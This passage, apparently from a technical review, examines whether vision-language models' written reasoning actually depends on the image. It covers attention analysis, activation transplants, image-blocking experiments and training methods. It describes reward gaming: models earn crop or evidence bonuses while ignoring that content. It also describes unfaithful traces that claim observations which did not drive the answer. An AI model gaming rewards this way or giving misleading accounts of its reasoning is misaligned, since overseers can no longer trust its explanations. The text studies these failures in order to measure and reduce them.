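Attention weights are the easiest to measure. Researchers can also record activations, the vectors that each layer computes for every token. They test whether either affects the answer by blocking attention between chosen tokens or by transplanting activations from one run of the model into another, as Rahimiakbar and colleagues did with Patchscopes. If a model writes "Object 3 is a white cup", researchers can use these methods to test whether the word "white" came from the visual tokens that cover the cup.

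### Why attention is weak evidence

An attention map shows the weights as bright and dark areas on the photograph. A bright spot on the white cup looks like proof that the model used the cup, but the weights are only half of the calculation. Each layer contains many attention heads, which compute separate weights. For a new token, a head produces

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where wᵢ is the weight on token i and vᵢ is a vector that the head computes from that token's activation. The map leaves out the vectors. A head can put a large weight on the cup and retrieve its shape but not its colour, and later layers can disregard whatever it retrieves.

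In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.001 between how sharply focused a model's attention map was and whether its answer was correct, contrary to the common belief that a focused map indicates a reliable answer. They tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. When they hid the 30% of the image that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 to 11.3 points. The models therefore needed those regions, but the sharpness of the map did not indicate whether they had interpreted them correctly. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), which covers the same three model families, reports that a classifier trained on 11 features of the attention distinguished right answers from wrong ones only 52% to 55% of the time.

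Similar maps can also accompany different answers. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) compares pairs of medical scans in which a model answered wrongly from one and correctly from the other, and finds similar attention in both. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), models often focused on the right evidence but still gave a wrong answer, much as in the spot-the-difference pairs of Lv and colleagues.

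Attention maps sometimes show which image regions a model relies on. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component that selects image regions. Hiding the regions with the most attention reduced its accuracy on V* Bench from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%. *AnswerMap* (2026) cites a paper by Song and colleagues whose title gives the general conclusion, *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous*.

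A decline in attention to the image over the course of a trace is also hard to interpret. According to *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), models attend strongly to the image for the first few tens of tokens and then increasingly to their own text, which matches the decline Jin and colleagues measured. But averages can hide a few heads that keep returning to the image. In the models examined in *RECAP* (2026), ten heads, at most 4% of the total, accounted for at least 53% of the attention when a model returned to the image.

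*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that attention to the image fades after the early layers on general visual questions but stays high through the middle and deep layers when the task is to read text. A number drawn on a cup is text, so measuring the wrong layers could miss how the model uses it.

Attention is better evidence when researchers intervene on it. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), masking 20 heads removed most of the attention on the object named in the prompt, and the model then drew its box in the wrong place. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) identifies a set of heads in layer 19 as the source of the coordinates that Molmo-7B writes. These experiments show that particular heads control where a model points, though a model can point to the right cup and still get its colour wrong.

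### How a mark becomes attached to an object

The most direct evidence about why marks work comes from moving objects between pictures inside the model. In *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) generated 100 scenes of four rows, with one coloured shape and one of the symbols &, $, # and @ in each row. The symbols have no natural order, and their positions varied from scene to scene.

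The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one illustration, the first scene has a green square in the @ row, and the experiment proceeds as follows:

1. The model processes two scenes, and the researchers record the activations in all layers.
2. They copy the activations of the green square into the & row of the second scene, replacing those of the shape there. They also move the first scene's & object into the @ row. The activations of the symbols themselves stay as they were.
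3. They ask the model what is in row @ of the second scene.

Qwen named the green square, although it was next to &. A model relying on the layout would have named the shape now next to @. Across all the swaps, the share of answers that matched the layout fell from 100% to 2%, and 98% followed the transplanted object. Hasani and colleagues conclude that an object's activations contain a tag, which they call a Grounding ID, from the symbol beside it.

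A second version of the test makes it unlikely that the result came from information about the object's old position in the transplanted activations. The receiving scene had the symbols +, ×, % and !, and the researchers asked about a symbol such as &, which was no longer in the picture. The prompt allowed the answer "none". On questions the model had correctly answered with "none" before the transplant, it answered with the transplanted object 86% of the time afterwards.

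The activations for the blue cup in the photograph of the table would contain a tag for the number 1. When the question or the trace mentions object 1, the model could use the tag to retrieve information about the cup. Hasani and colleagues found signs of such retrieval in the middle and late layers. Some heads, particularly in layer 16, paid more attention to the object with the matching tag than to the object next to the symbol. The model began to favour the tagged object as its answer in layers 20 to 27.

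A test of answers alone can't distinguish a model that only cites a number from one that uses the number to retrieve an object. The researchers changed which object carried the tag, and the answer changed accordingly. This is strong evidence that a mark can connect a word to the contents of a region, at least when the question names the mark and the answer is a word or two. It does not show that the model uses those contents in the later steps of a longer trace.

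Hasani and colleagues then tested whether such marks make descriptions more accurate by asking Qwen to list the 20 coloured shapes in a crowded scene. In the table, precision is the share of listed shapes that were in the picture, recall is the share of the picture's shapes that Qwen listed, and accuracy is a stricter overall score.

| Marks on the image | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
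| None | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Symbol for each row, lines between rows | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Symbol for each row, no lines | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Box around each object | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Symbol on each object | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The marks in the last two table rows are the most similar to detector marks, and they helped less than labelled rows in the image. Boxes still nearly tripled accuracy, but symbols on the objects lowered recall below the level without marks. Unlike scattered marks, labelled rows give the model an order for scanning the picture. The causal test is somewhat closer to Set-of-Mark prompting than this comparison suggests, because each image row in that test held a single object with its own symbol.

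Marks also worked better when the prompt mentioned them. Accuracy was 0.24 when row symbols and lines appeared only in the image, 0.24 when the rows and symbols appeared only in the prompt, and 0.40 with both. Attention to the image also declined more slowly as the description grew longer, although that alone would not explain the gain.

Hasani and colleagues divided COCO photographs with a labelled grid. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 32.4% to 27.2% for Qwen and from 29.2% to 23.2% for GPT-4o. But on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, the grid lowered Qwen's accuracy by about four points. Qwen gave more wrong "no" answers, often about objects that crossed a grid line. A detector's masks would avoid that problem because they follow the objects' outlines.

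### Two routes from the image to the answer

Visual information can reach an answer without the answer's tokens attending to the image. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found that models could describe a picture in surprising detail with access only to the activations of the prompt's words. Those words come after the image in the input, so the model can store visual information in them before it starts to answer.

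*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) measures when models use a direct route for visual information and when they use a text-mediated one. On the direct route, the information moves straight from the image tokens to the final token of the input, from which the model predicts its answer. On the text-mediated route, it moves first to the words of the question and then to the final token.

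To separate the two, they ran a model on pairs of images that called for different answers to the same question. For questions about left and right, the second image was often the first one flipped. They then copied activations from the second run into the first, either for the image tokens, the question's words or the final token. The effect on the answer was

restoration score = (P_patched − P_original) / (P_second − P_original)

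where each P is the probability of the answer that fits the second image: after the transplant, in the original run and in the second run. A score of 1 means that the transplanted activations were enough to switch the answer completely.

The tests covered three tasks: naming an object (recognition), giving its position relative to another object (relations), and saying where it is in the picture (localization). The next table gives the percentage of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers that followed the words when the question's words came from one image and the visual tokens from the other.

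| Task | Generated shapes | Photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Relations | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Localization | 0.0 | 89.9 |

For "Which object is the cup to the left of the laptop?", these results suggest that the model's representations of the question's words would contain much of the relevant visual information before the trace begins. An attention map for the answer might then show almost no attention to the cups, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored them. Because visual information passes through the question's words, a model could also settle on an answer before it writes its first observation, though Salazar and colleagues didn't test whether that happens.

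The wording of the prompt can change which route the model uses. Giving the model a fixed list of possible answers shifted recognition towards the text-mediated route, with little change in accuracy. A prompt that asks for one of four numbers might have the same effect.

Salazar and colleagues also blocked attention along each route. Blocking the final token from attending to the image changed accuracy by at most 3.6 points on any task. This was true even for recognition, where the transplants had shown that the model normally used that route, because the model switched to the other one. Blocking the question's words from attending to the image lowered accuracy more, by 34.9 points on relations in photographs and 18.3 points on localization.

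If a model stays accurate in a blocking experiment, it can manage without the blocked connection, but it may still rely on that connection when nothing is blocked. Transplant experiments are better evidence of what the model normally uses, because they leave both sources available.

### Cutting off the image while the model writes

Salazar and colleagues studied mainly one-word answers. For longer replies, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocked attention to the image at different points in the text. Each experiment has two cutoffs. The layer cutoff ℓ blocks access from layer ℓ upwards, and the token cutoff τ blocks it in every layer once the model has written τ tokens. Everything that the model computed earlier stays available, including any visual information stored in the words of the question. They measured

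knockout loss = accuracy without the block − accuracy with the block

The main model was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers. One task was to count the objects of a given colour in a generated scene with six or seven objects. When the model answered immediately, blocking the image during the answer had no observed effect. The model had already extracted the necessary information from the image while processing the question, mainly in layers below about 44.

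When the model reasoned in steps, the same block reduced accuracy. In one set of 50 scenes, blocking from the start reduced it by 24 or 28 points, depending on technical settings. When the block began after 32 tokens, the loss was still about two thirds as large as when it began after one token. When it began after 64 tokens, a few dozen words, the loss was small. On counting questions about photographs, the loss had disappeared by 32 tokens. In the generated scenes, blocking only the layers from 40 upwards reduced accuracy about as much as blocking all of them.

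Written steps therefore changed how the model used the image. On the photographs, the model was no more accurate with written steps than when it answered immediately, so comparing scores would not have revealed the change.

The number of tokens mattered less than what the model had written. In a second task, the model first learned which quarter of a scene contained, for example, the only red triangle, and then had to count the blue objects in that quarter. For each reply, Osaka and colleagues set one cutoff just before the model named the colour of another object in that quarter, and another after it had stated enough colours to determine the count. Blocking the image at the first cutoff lowered the model's score by 16.7 points, but blocking it at the second did not lower it.

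Supplying the colours in the prompt also removed the loss, but a description of similar form without the colours did not. The model seems to need the image only until the relevant facts are in the text. With a detector-marked prompt, access to the image would therefore matter most during the opening list ("1 is a blue cup").

Blocking attention might also simply disrupt the model, so Osaka and colleagues kept the model's text and replaced the image's stored activations with those from a scene in which some objects had other colours. This moved the model's answers towards the count in the new scene when done before the model had stated the colours, but produced no observed shift when done afterwards. Recolouring an object in another quarter, which left the correct count unchanged, caused no clear loss of accuracy, and this is evidence against general disruption.

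### "Looking again at object 3"

Suppose a trace lists "3 is a white cup" and later adds "Looking again at object 3, I can confirm that it is white." If the results from the generated scenes carry over, blocking the model's access to the image before the second sentence would leave the answer unchanged. The model could have written the confirmation from its own earlier words, so treating it as a second observation would give the claim too much credit. This fits the finding in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* that models usually fail to notice when someone replaces the image during their reasoning.

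An early cutoff doesn't prove the sentence is false, because the second look may have been real but redundant, like some of the crops. The cutoff also doesn't apply to new information. If the second sentence says the cup has a chipped handle, which the trace had not mentioned, the model probably still needs the image to write it correctly.

To test the confirmation more directly, an experimenter could replace the white cup's stored activations with those of a blue cup just before the model writes "Looking again". If the model still confirmed that the cup was white, the confirmation would not be based on a new look at the cup. Osaka and colleagues ran a similar test, but they scored the final count, not the individual sentences.

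In another of their experiments, the model depended on the image to different degrees even though the visible text was identical, so the text alone can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. They had the model continue twice from the same first 64 tokens of a reply, once with the question's words able to attend to the image and once without. Blocking the image from that point on lowered the score by 6 points in the first case (87% to 81%) and by 14 in the second (80% to 66%). The 8-point difference between these drops is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 15.

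### Open models and simple scenes

Experiments that change activations require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't run them on the leading commercial models. Hasani and colleagues tested GPT-4o only through its answers. They did their transplants on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the largest model in the blocking and transplant studies has 32 billion parameters. Salazar and colleagues found the same two routes in models from three families and in larger versions of Qwen3-VL, so the routes are unlikely to be specific to one small model.

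The findings about when the model uses the image carry over less well to InternVL3-14B, on which Osaka and colleagues repeated several experiments. InternVL3 also needed the image during step-by-step answers, but in the follow-up counting task, supplying the colours in the prompt made less difference than it had for Qwen. They tested only Qwen, on generated scenes, when comparing cutoffs before and after the model stated the colours. The later cutoff also comes further into the reply, when the model may already have settled on an answer, so they don't claim that writing the colours caused the change.

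The transplants also create combinations that no real photograph would produce, such as question tokens that carry information from one image alongside the visual tokens of another. None of these experiments combined a detector's marks on a cluttered photograph with a long reasoning trace. The closest was the symbol test of Hasani and colleagues, which used four objects in four neat rows.

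## Trials of methods meant to make explanations depend on the image

A method meant to make visual explanations more faithful may make the stated observations more accurate, make the answer depend more on the cited part of the image, or make the answer depend more on the written reasoning. One of these can improve while another stays the same or gets worse. Self-reflection and SAGE, for example, mainly made the observations more accurate.

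### Rewarding crops that contain the answer

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The developers of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner rewarded correct answers and the use of crops. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why wrong crops hardly affected those models' answers. The reward did not require a crop to show anything useful, so a model could earn it by cropping a patch of sky and reaching the right answer by reasoning in text. They think a model is most likely to start doing this early in training, when it is still bad at choosing crops, and that it then continues.

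Their own reward also considers what the crops contain:

reward = r_acc + r_format + α × r_s × r_m

The first two terms reward a right answer and the required format. The sufficiency term, r_s, is 1 if a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 if it can't. The minimality term, r_m, compares the size of the crops with those in other replies to the same question:

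r_m = average number of crop tokens per reply / number of crop tokens in this reply

Liu and colleagues set α to 0.5 and capped r_m at 2. Suppose the question is which cup is left of the laptop, and the replies use 200 crop tokens on average. A reply whose crop shows both cups and the laptop in 100 tokens gets a bonus of 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. A reply that shows the same objects in 400 tokens gets 0.25. A reply that crops the phone gets no bonus, however small the crop is, because the two terms are multiplied.

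The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with this reward, otherwise mostly following Pixel-Reasoner's procedure. The table compares the two models on V* Bench. The effects are the changes in accuracy after they corrupted the text or the crops.

| Measure | Pixel-Reasoner | New reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient crops according to GPT-4o (%) | 40.98 | 75.92 |
| Sufficient crops according to people (%) | 43.72 | 71.73 |
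| Textual Effect (points) | −8.20 | −17.80 |
| Visual Effect (points) | −1.64 | −3.66 |
| Right answers (%) | 85.86 | 91.10 |

The crops clearly improved, but the answers still depended on them only slightly. Misplacing the crops reduced the new model's correct answers by a net seven out of 191 questions, a statistically significant loss. The losses from replacing the crops with noise (six answers) and from masking the relevant object inside them (five) were not significant, and neither were the average visual effects on HR-Bench. The new model could usually answer without a good crop, probably because it still had the original photograph.

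Dependence on the text rose much more. On HR-Bench 4K, the textual effect went from −4.51 to −17.80 points, so a false sentence in the trace did more damage than before. One possible reason is that the text now contains more of what the crops show, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The improvement in the crops is also less certain for questions about how two objects are arranged, like the one about the cup and the laptop. GPT-4o judged 55.3% of the new model's crops sufficient, up from 34.7% for Pixel-Reasoner. Human judges found a smaller increase, from 30.6% to 38.2%.

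Models with better crops did not reliably give better answers. DeepEyes answered more HR-Bench 4K questions correctly than the new model (76.25% against 72.50%), although fewer of its crops were sufficient. Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between faithfulness and accuracy across models and question types. They still consider faithfulness valuable when someone must be able to inspect the evidence.

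They also trained the same starting model with simpler rewards. When they rewarded only correct answers and format, 28.8% of the crops on V* Bench were sufficient. With Pixel-Reasoner's bonus for using crops, the figure was 7.9%. The released Pixel-Reasoner did much better than that, so such a bonus doesn't always lead to insufficient crops, but it doesn't prevent them. The minimality term was also necessary, because without it the model learned to select the entire photograph as its crop, usually twice.

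Some newer methods still reward the presence of evidence. *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement* (2026) gives a bonus when the answer is right and the model has inserted visual evidence into its reasoning at least once. A model could insert the evidence, ignore it and still get the bonus. *RegionReasoner* (2026) rewards traces that cite the required boxes and penalises invented coordinates. A similar reward for marked images would discourage a model from citing a numbered object that doesn't exist, but it would also reward citing a real one that had no effect on the answer.

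### Hiding the region during training

A more direct approach is to hide a region during training and reward the model if its answer becomes less likely. *Evidence-RL* (2026) does this by replacing the visual tokens of an object with the average of neighbouring tokens. For each region, it computes

drop = log P(answer | full image) − log P(answer | image without the region)

Hiding any part of an image may disturb a model, so the method also hides regions of the same size elsewhere. It then compares the drops:

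margin = tanh((drop for the object − average drop elsewhere) / standard deviation of the drops elsewhere)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. A right answer gets a larger reward when the margin is high, for example when the model correctly answers "white" and hiding the white cup lowers the probability of that answer much more than hiding a piece of tabletop does.

The method can give different rewards to replies with identical answers. This happened in 90% of the groups of replies on counting tasks but only 5% on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, so the method had far fewer of these differences to use on the yes-or-no questions.

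Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 61.19% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 67.13%, compared with 63.99% for the best earlier training method. This is a good result, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the explanations are faithful. The reward also depends only on whether the answer relies on a region, so the written explanation could still give another reason. The regions came from COCO's object annotations, which may not cover the evidence for a given question. With a detector-marked image, a trainer could instead hide the mask that the trace cites.

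*Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) ties the test more closely to the reasoning trace by hiding the image regions that each reply's reasoning attends to. It uses the resulting drop in probability to adjust a reward based on how often the model gives the same answer.

*Faithful-MR1* combines hidden regions with direct training of attention. Gemini 3 Flash first drew boxes around the relevant parts of each training image, with the question and the correct answer available to it. In the first stage, the model processes a special "focus" token before it reasons. If s is the share of that token's attention that falls inside the boxes, training minimises

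loss = −0.8 log s − 0.2 log(1 − s)

which is lowest when s is 0.8. In the second stage, a program masks the boxed regions and finds the words in the reply whose predicted probabilities change most. A right answer earns a bonus if those words give the image more than twice as much attention as the other words do.

Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 45.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 47.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 51.3% with the full method. Of the full method's 3.4-point gain over ordinary reinforcement learning, the extra training examples contributed 0.7, the focus token 0.6 and the attention bonus 2.1. In tests on a smaller model, the highest settings for attention training made the model less consistent across variants of the same problem than no attention training.

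The paper also measures faithfulness, using 788 replies to mathematical problems that can't be solved without the diagram. Gemini 3 Flash listed the facts needed from each diagram and read the traces. Perception Coverage is the share of these facts that the trace states correctly. Faithful Use is the share of the correctly stated facts that the trace then uses as premises without contradicting them. The table gives percentages.

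| Model | Perception Coverage | Faithful Use | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2 | 63.3 | 26.5 |
| With VPPO | 65.1 | 62.9 | 41.9 |
| With Faithful-MR1 | 61.3 | 66.7 | 45.1 |

Faithful Use rose by 3.4 points, but the trained model stated fewer facts. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all facts that a trace both states and uses, which is about 41% before and after training. The trained model mentioned fewer facts it didn't need, which makes its traces easier to read, but it didn't use more of the evidence.

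*Faithful-MR1* concludes that faithful use influences accuracy more directly than perception does. The results for VPPO, an earlier method that concentrates training on words that depend on the image, don't fit this well, because it raised accuracy by 15.4 points while both measures barely changed. Faithful Use is also a judgment about the text, so it can't show whether the derivation produced the answer.

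### Giving the written reasoning more weight

Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa (2026), in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, tried to make a model's reasoning affect its answer without training the model. They changed how it combines its reasoning with the image when it produces the answer. The model first writes its reasoning (the rationale), then receives it back with the image and question in a second step.

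They first swapped rationales. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, Gemma 3 12B answered 41.76% correctly with its own rationale and 41.75% with a rationale about a different photograph and question. Without the image, accuracy was 37.87% with the right rationale and 16.21% with the wrong one. The model could use the text, but its content made almost no difference to accuracy when the photograph was available.

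Their method, RED, calculates two sets of probabilities for each word of the answer, one from the image and one from the rationale, and multiplies them:

P(word) ∝ P(word | image, question) × P(word | rationale, question)^λ

The exponent λ sets how strongly the text influences the answer. Suppose λ is 1 and the image-based probabilities are 60% for object 1 and 40% for object 3. If the rationale favours object 1 by 90% to 10%, the combined probability of object 1 is 93%. If the rationale wrongly favours object 3 by the same margin, the model answers 3 with a probability of 86%, although the image favoured object 1.

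Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the method by giving the models rationales of different quality, each a structured list of objects, attributes and relations. The table shows percentage accuracy on GQA.

| Model | Method | Own rationale | GPT-4's rationale | Unrelated rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary | 44.50 | 45.61 | 44.30 |
| Gemma 3 12B | RED | 47.50 | 50.04 | 43.29 |
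| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Ordinary | 46.69 | 50.85 | 51.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | RED | 61.92 | 63.11 | 41.74 |

An unrelated rationale lowered Qwen's score by 20 points with RED, whereas Qwen had previously done better with an unrelated rationale than with its own. Of all these remedies, RED gives the clearest evidence that answers came to depend on the content of the rationale. Qwen scored 60.88% when it answered directly, so RED's gain in accuracy mostly restored what Qwen had lost by using an ordinary rationale.

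The answer depends on the rationale because the formula includes a separate text-based term in the calculation of every word. But that term is calculated without access to the image, so the method increases dependence on what the model wrote, whether or not the rationale is true. The image-based term also influences the answer separately, and the rationale may not mention what it contributed.

Some of the effect may come from copying an answer already stated in the rationale. In one example, the rationale ends by saying that a fire hydrant is on the grass, and RED gives the answer "grass". When Rahimiakbar and colleagues removed the answer from an explanation, the remaining text had almost no effect. Repeating the RED experiment with the answers removed from the rationales would show how much the observations themselves matter.

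### Checking the text after the model has written it

Other methods leave the model alone and check its text. Yi and Shang (2026), in *CoRGI*, use a detector for this:

1. The model writes its reasoning.
2. A small classifier picks out the steps that need visual evidence.
3. Grounding DINO finds a region for each of those steps.
4. A vision-language model describes the region, with the step as context.
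5. The model receives the question, its original reasoning and the new descriptions, and writes a final answer.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this method scored 61.2% on HallusionBench, 62.2% on MathVista and 82.8% on ScienceQA, compared with 57.2%, 60.2% and 82.7% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Direct answers scored 60.3%, 61.3% and 81.2%, so the method improved on them by only 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points.

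Yi and Shang emphasise the comparison with direct answers, which makes some gains look larger. On one task, LLaVA-1.6 had to choose the reason for a given answer, and its accuracy rose from 37.1% with direct answers to 53.0% with the visual check. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning had already reached 50.7%, so the visual check added only 2.3 points. The detector's contribution also seems modest. When Qwen described the full image instead of selected regions, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.5 points, depending on the task.

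Yi and Shang say that the method improves "explanation faithfulness", but their main measure is accuracy. Human raters also found the explanations more accurate and helpful, but such ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Yi and Shang write in the abstract that the method filters or corrects unsupported claims, but they acknowledge in the conclusion that it doesn't revise the reasoning chain. A false sentence can therefore remain in the chain next to a description that contradicts it.

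*R-CoV* does revise the model's reply. It draws a thin red box where the model says an object is, asks for seven descriptions of that region, and treats the object as absent if none of the seven mentions it. GPT-3.5 then rewrites the reply. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 30%, and Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 42% to 30%. With correct boxes for the objects that were present, LLaVA-1.5's share fell further, to 24%.

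*R-CoV* also directly compares drawn boxes with crops. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.0% without the checking step. With it, accuracy was 91.6% using drawn boxes, 89.7% using the unmarked image with coordinates in the prompt, and 83.9% using crops. *R-CoV* attributes the poor result for crops to the loss of context. The default box style scored best of those tested on the same questions, which may have slightly inflated the score for drawn boxes.

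These improvements make the model's writing more accurate, but they don't show why it made the original mistake. In one case, LLaVA had described a handbag that wasn't in the picture, and when asked to locate it, drew a box around a hand. That box is a useful clue to the error, but the language model that rewrote the reply never received the image, and it just left out the handbag.

A correction can make a trace less faithful. Suppose a checker corrects the trace in which the model counted the phone as a third cup, but the answer, that there are more cups than laptops, stays the same. Every statement in the trace is now true, but the trace no longer shows that the model reached its answer by counting three cups. If the model instead answers again from the corrected text, the trace may be faithful to the second answer, though not to the first. Anyone investigating errors will therefore need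 the original trace.

### Training on explanations with boxes

Developers can also train models on explanations that already point to the image. *VG-CoT* contains 13,826 questions, with explanations written by GPT-4o, which had the correct answers in its prompt. After training on this dataset, four open models answered more questions correctly, and GPT-4o rated their explanations more highly.

*VG-CoT* also reports a "Faithful Score":

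Faithful Score = well-rated explanations with a right answer / all well-rated explanations

An explanation is well rated if GPT-4o gives it at least 4 out of 5. The score measures how often a well-rated explanation comes with a right answer, so a model can score well even if its explanations never affect its answers. The table shows the results (%) before and after training for two of the models.

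| Model | Explanation quality | Right answers | Faithful Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.0 → 89.5 | 68.5 → 73.6 | 70.0 → 75.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 76.2 → 87.3 | 58.2 → 63.2 | 69.7 → 66.2 |

Qwen's Faithful Score is close to its plain accuracy and rose with it. LLaVA's fell because its explanations became convincing faster than its answers became correct. After training, a larger share of LLaVA's well-rated explanations came with wrong answers. GPT-4o both wrote the training explanations and graded the results, so some of the improvement in explanation quality may reflect a preference for its own style.

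The boxes were often inaccurate too. The trained LLaVA-1.5-13B had an average precision of 48.7% when a box had to overlap the reference box by at least half, and 33.6% when the threshold was three quarters. The automatic pipeline produced the reference boxes, so these scores measure agreement with a detector rather than with the true positions.

*Be Faithful When Response* (2026) selects its training examples more strictly. A judge model scores each trace on visual grounding, causal necessity, consistency and overall faithfulness. The method keeps only traces that get full marks on all four and a positive score in tests that intervene on the reasoning. This removes polished explanations that had no measurable effect on the answer, whereas *VG-CoT*'s procedure would keep them. A model trained on the remaining examples may still learn to imitate their wording without relying on it.
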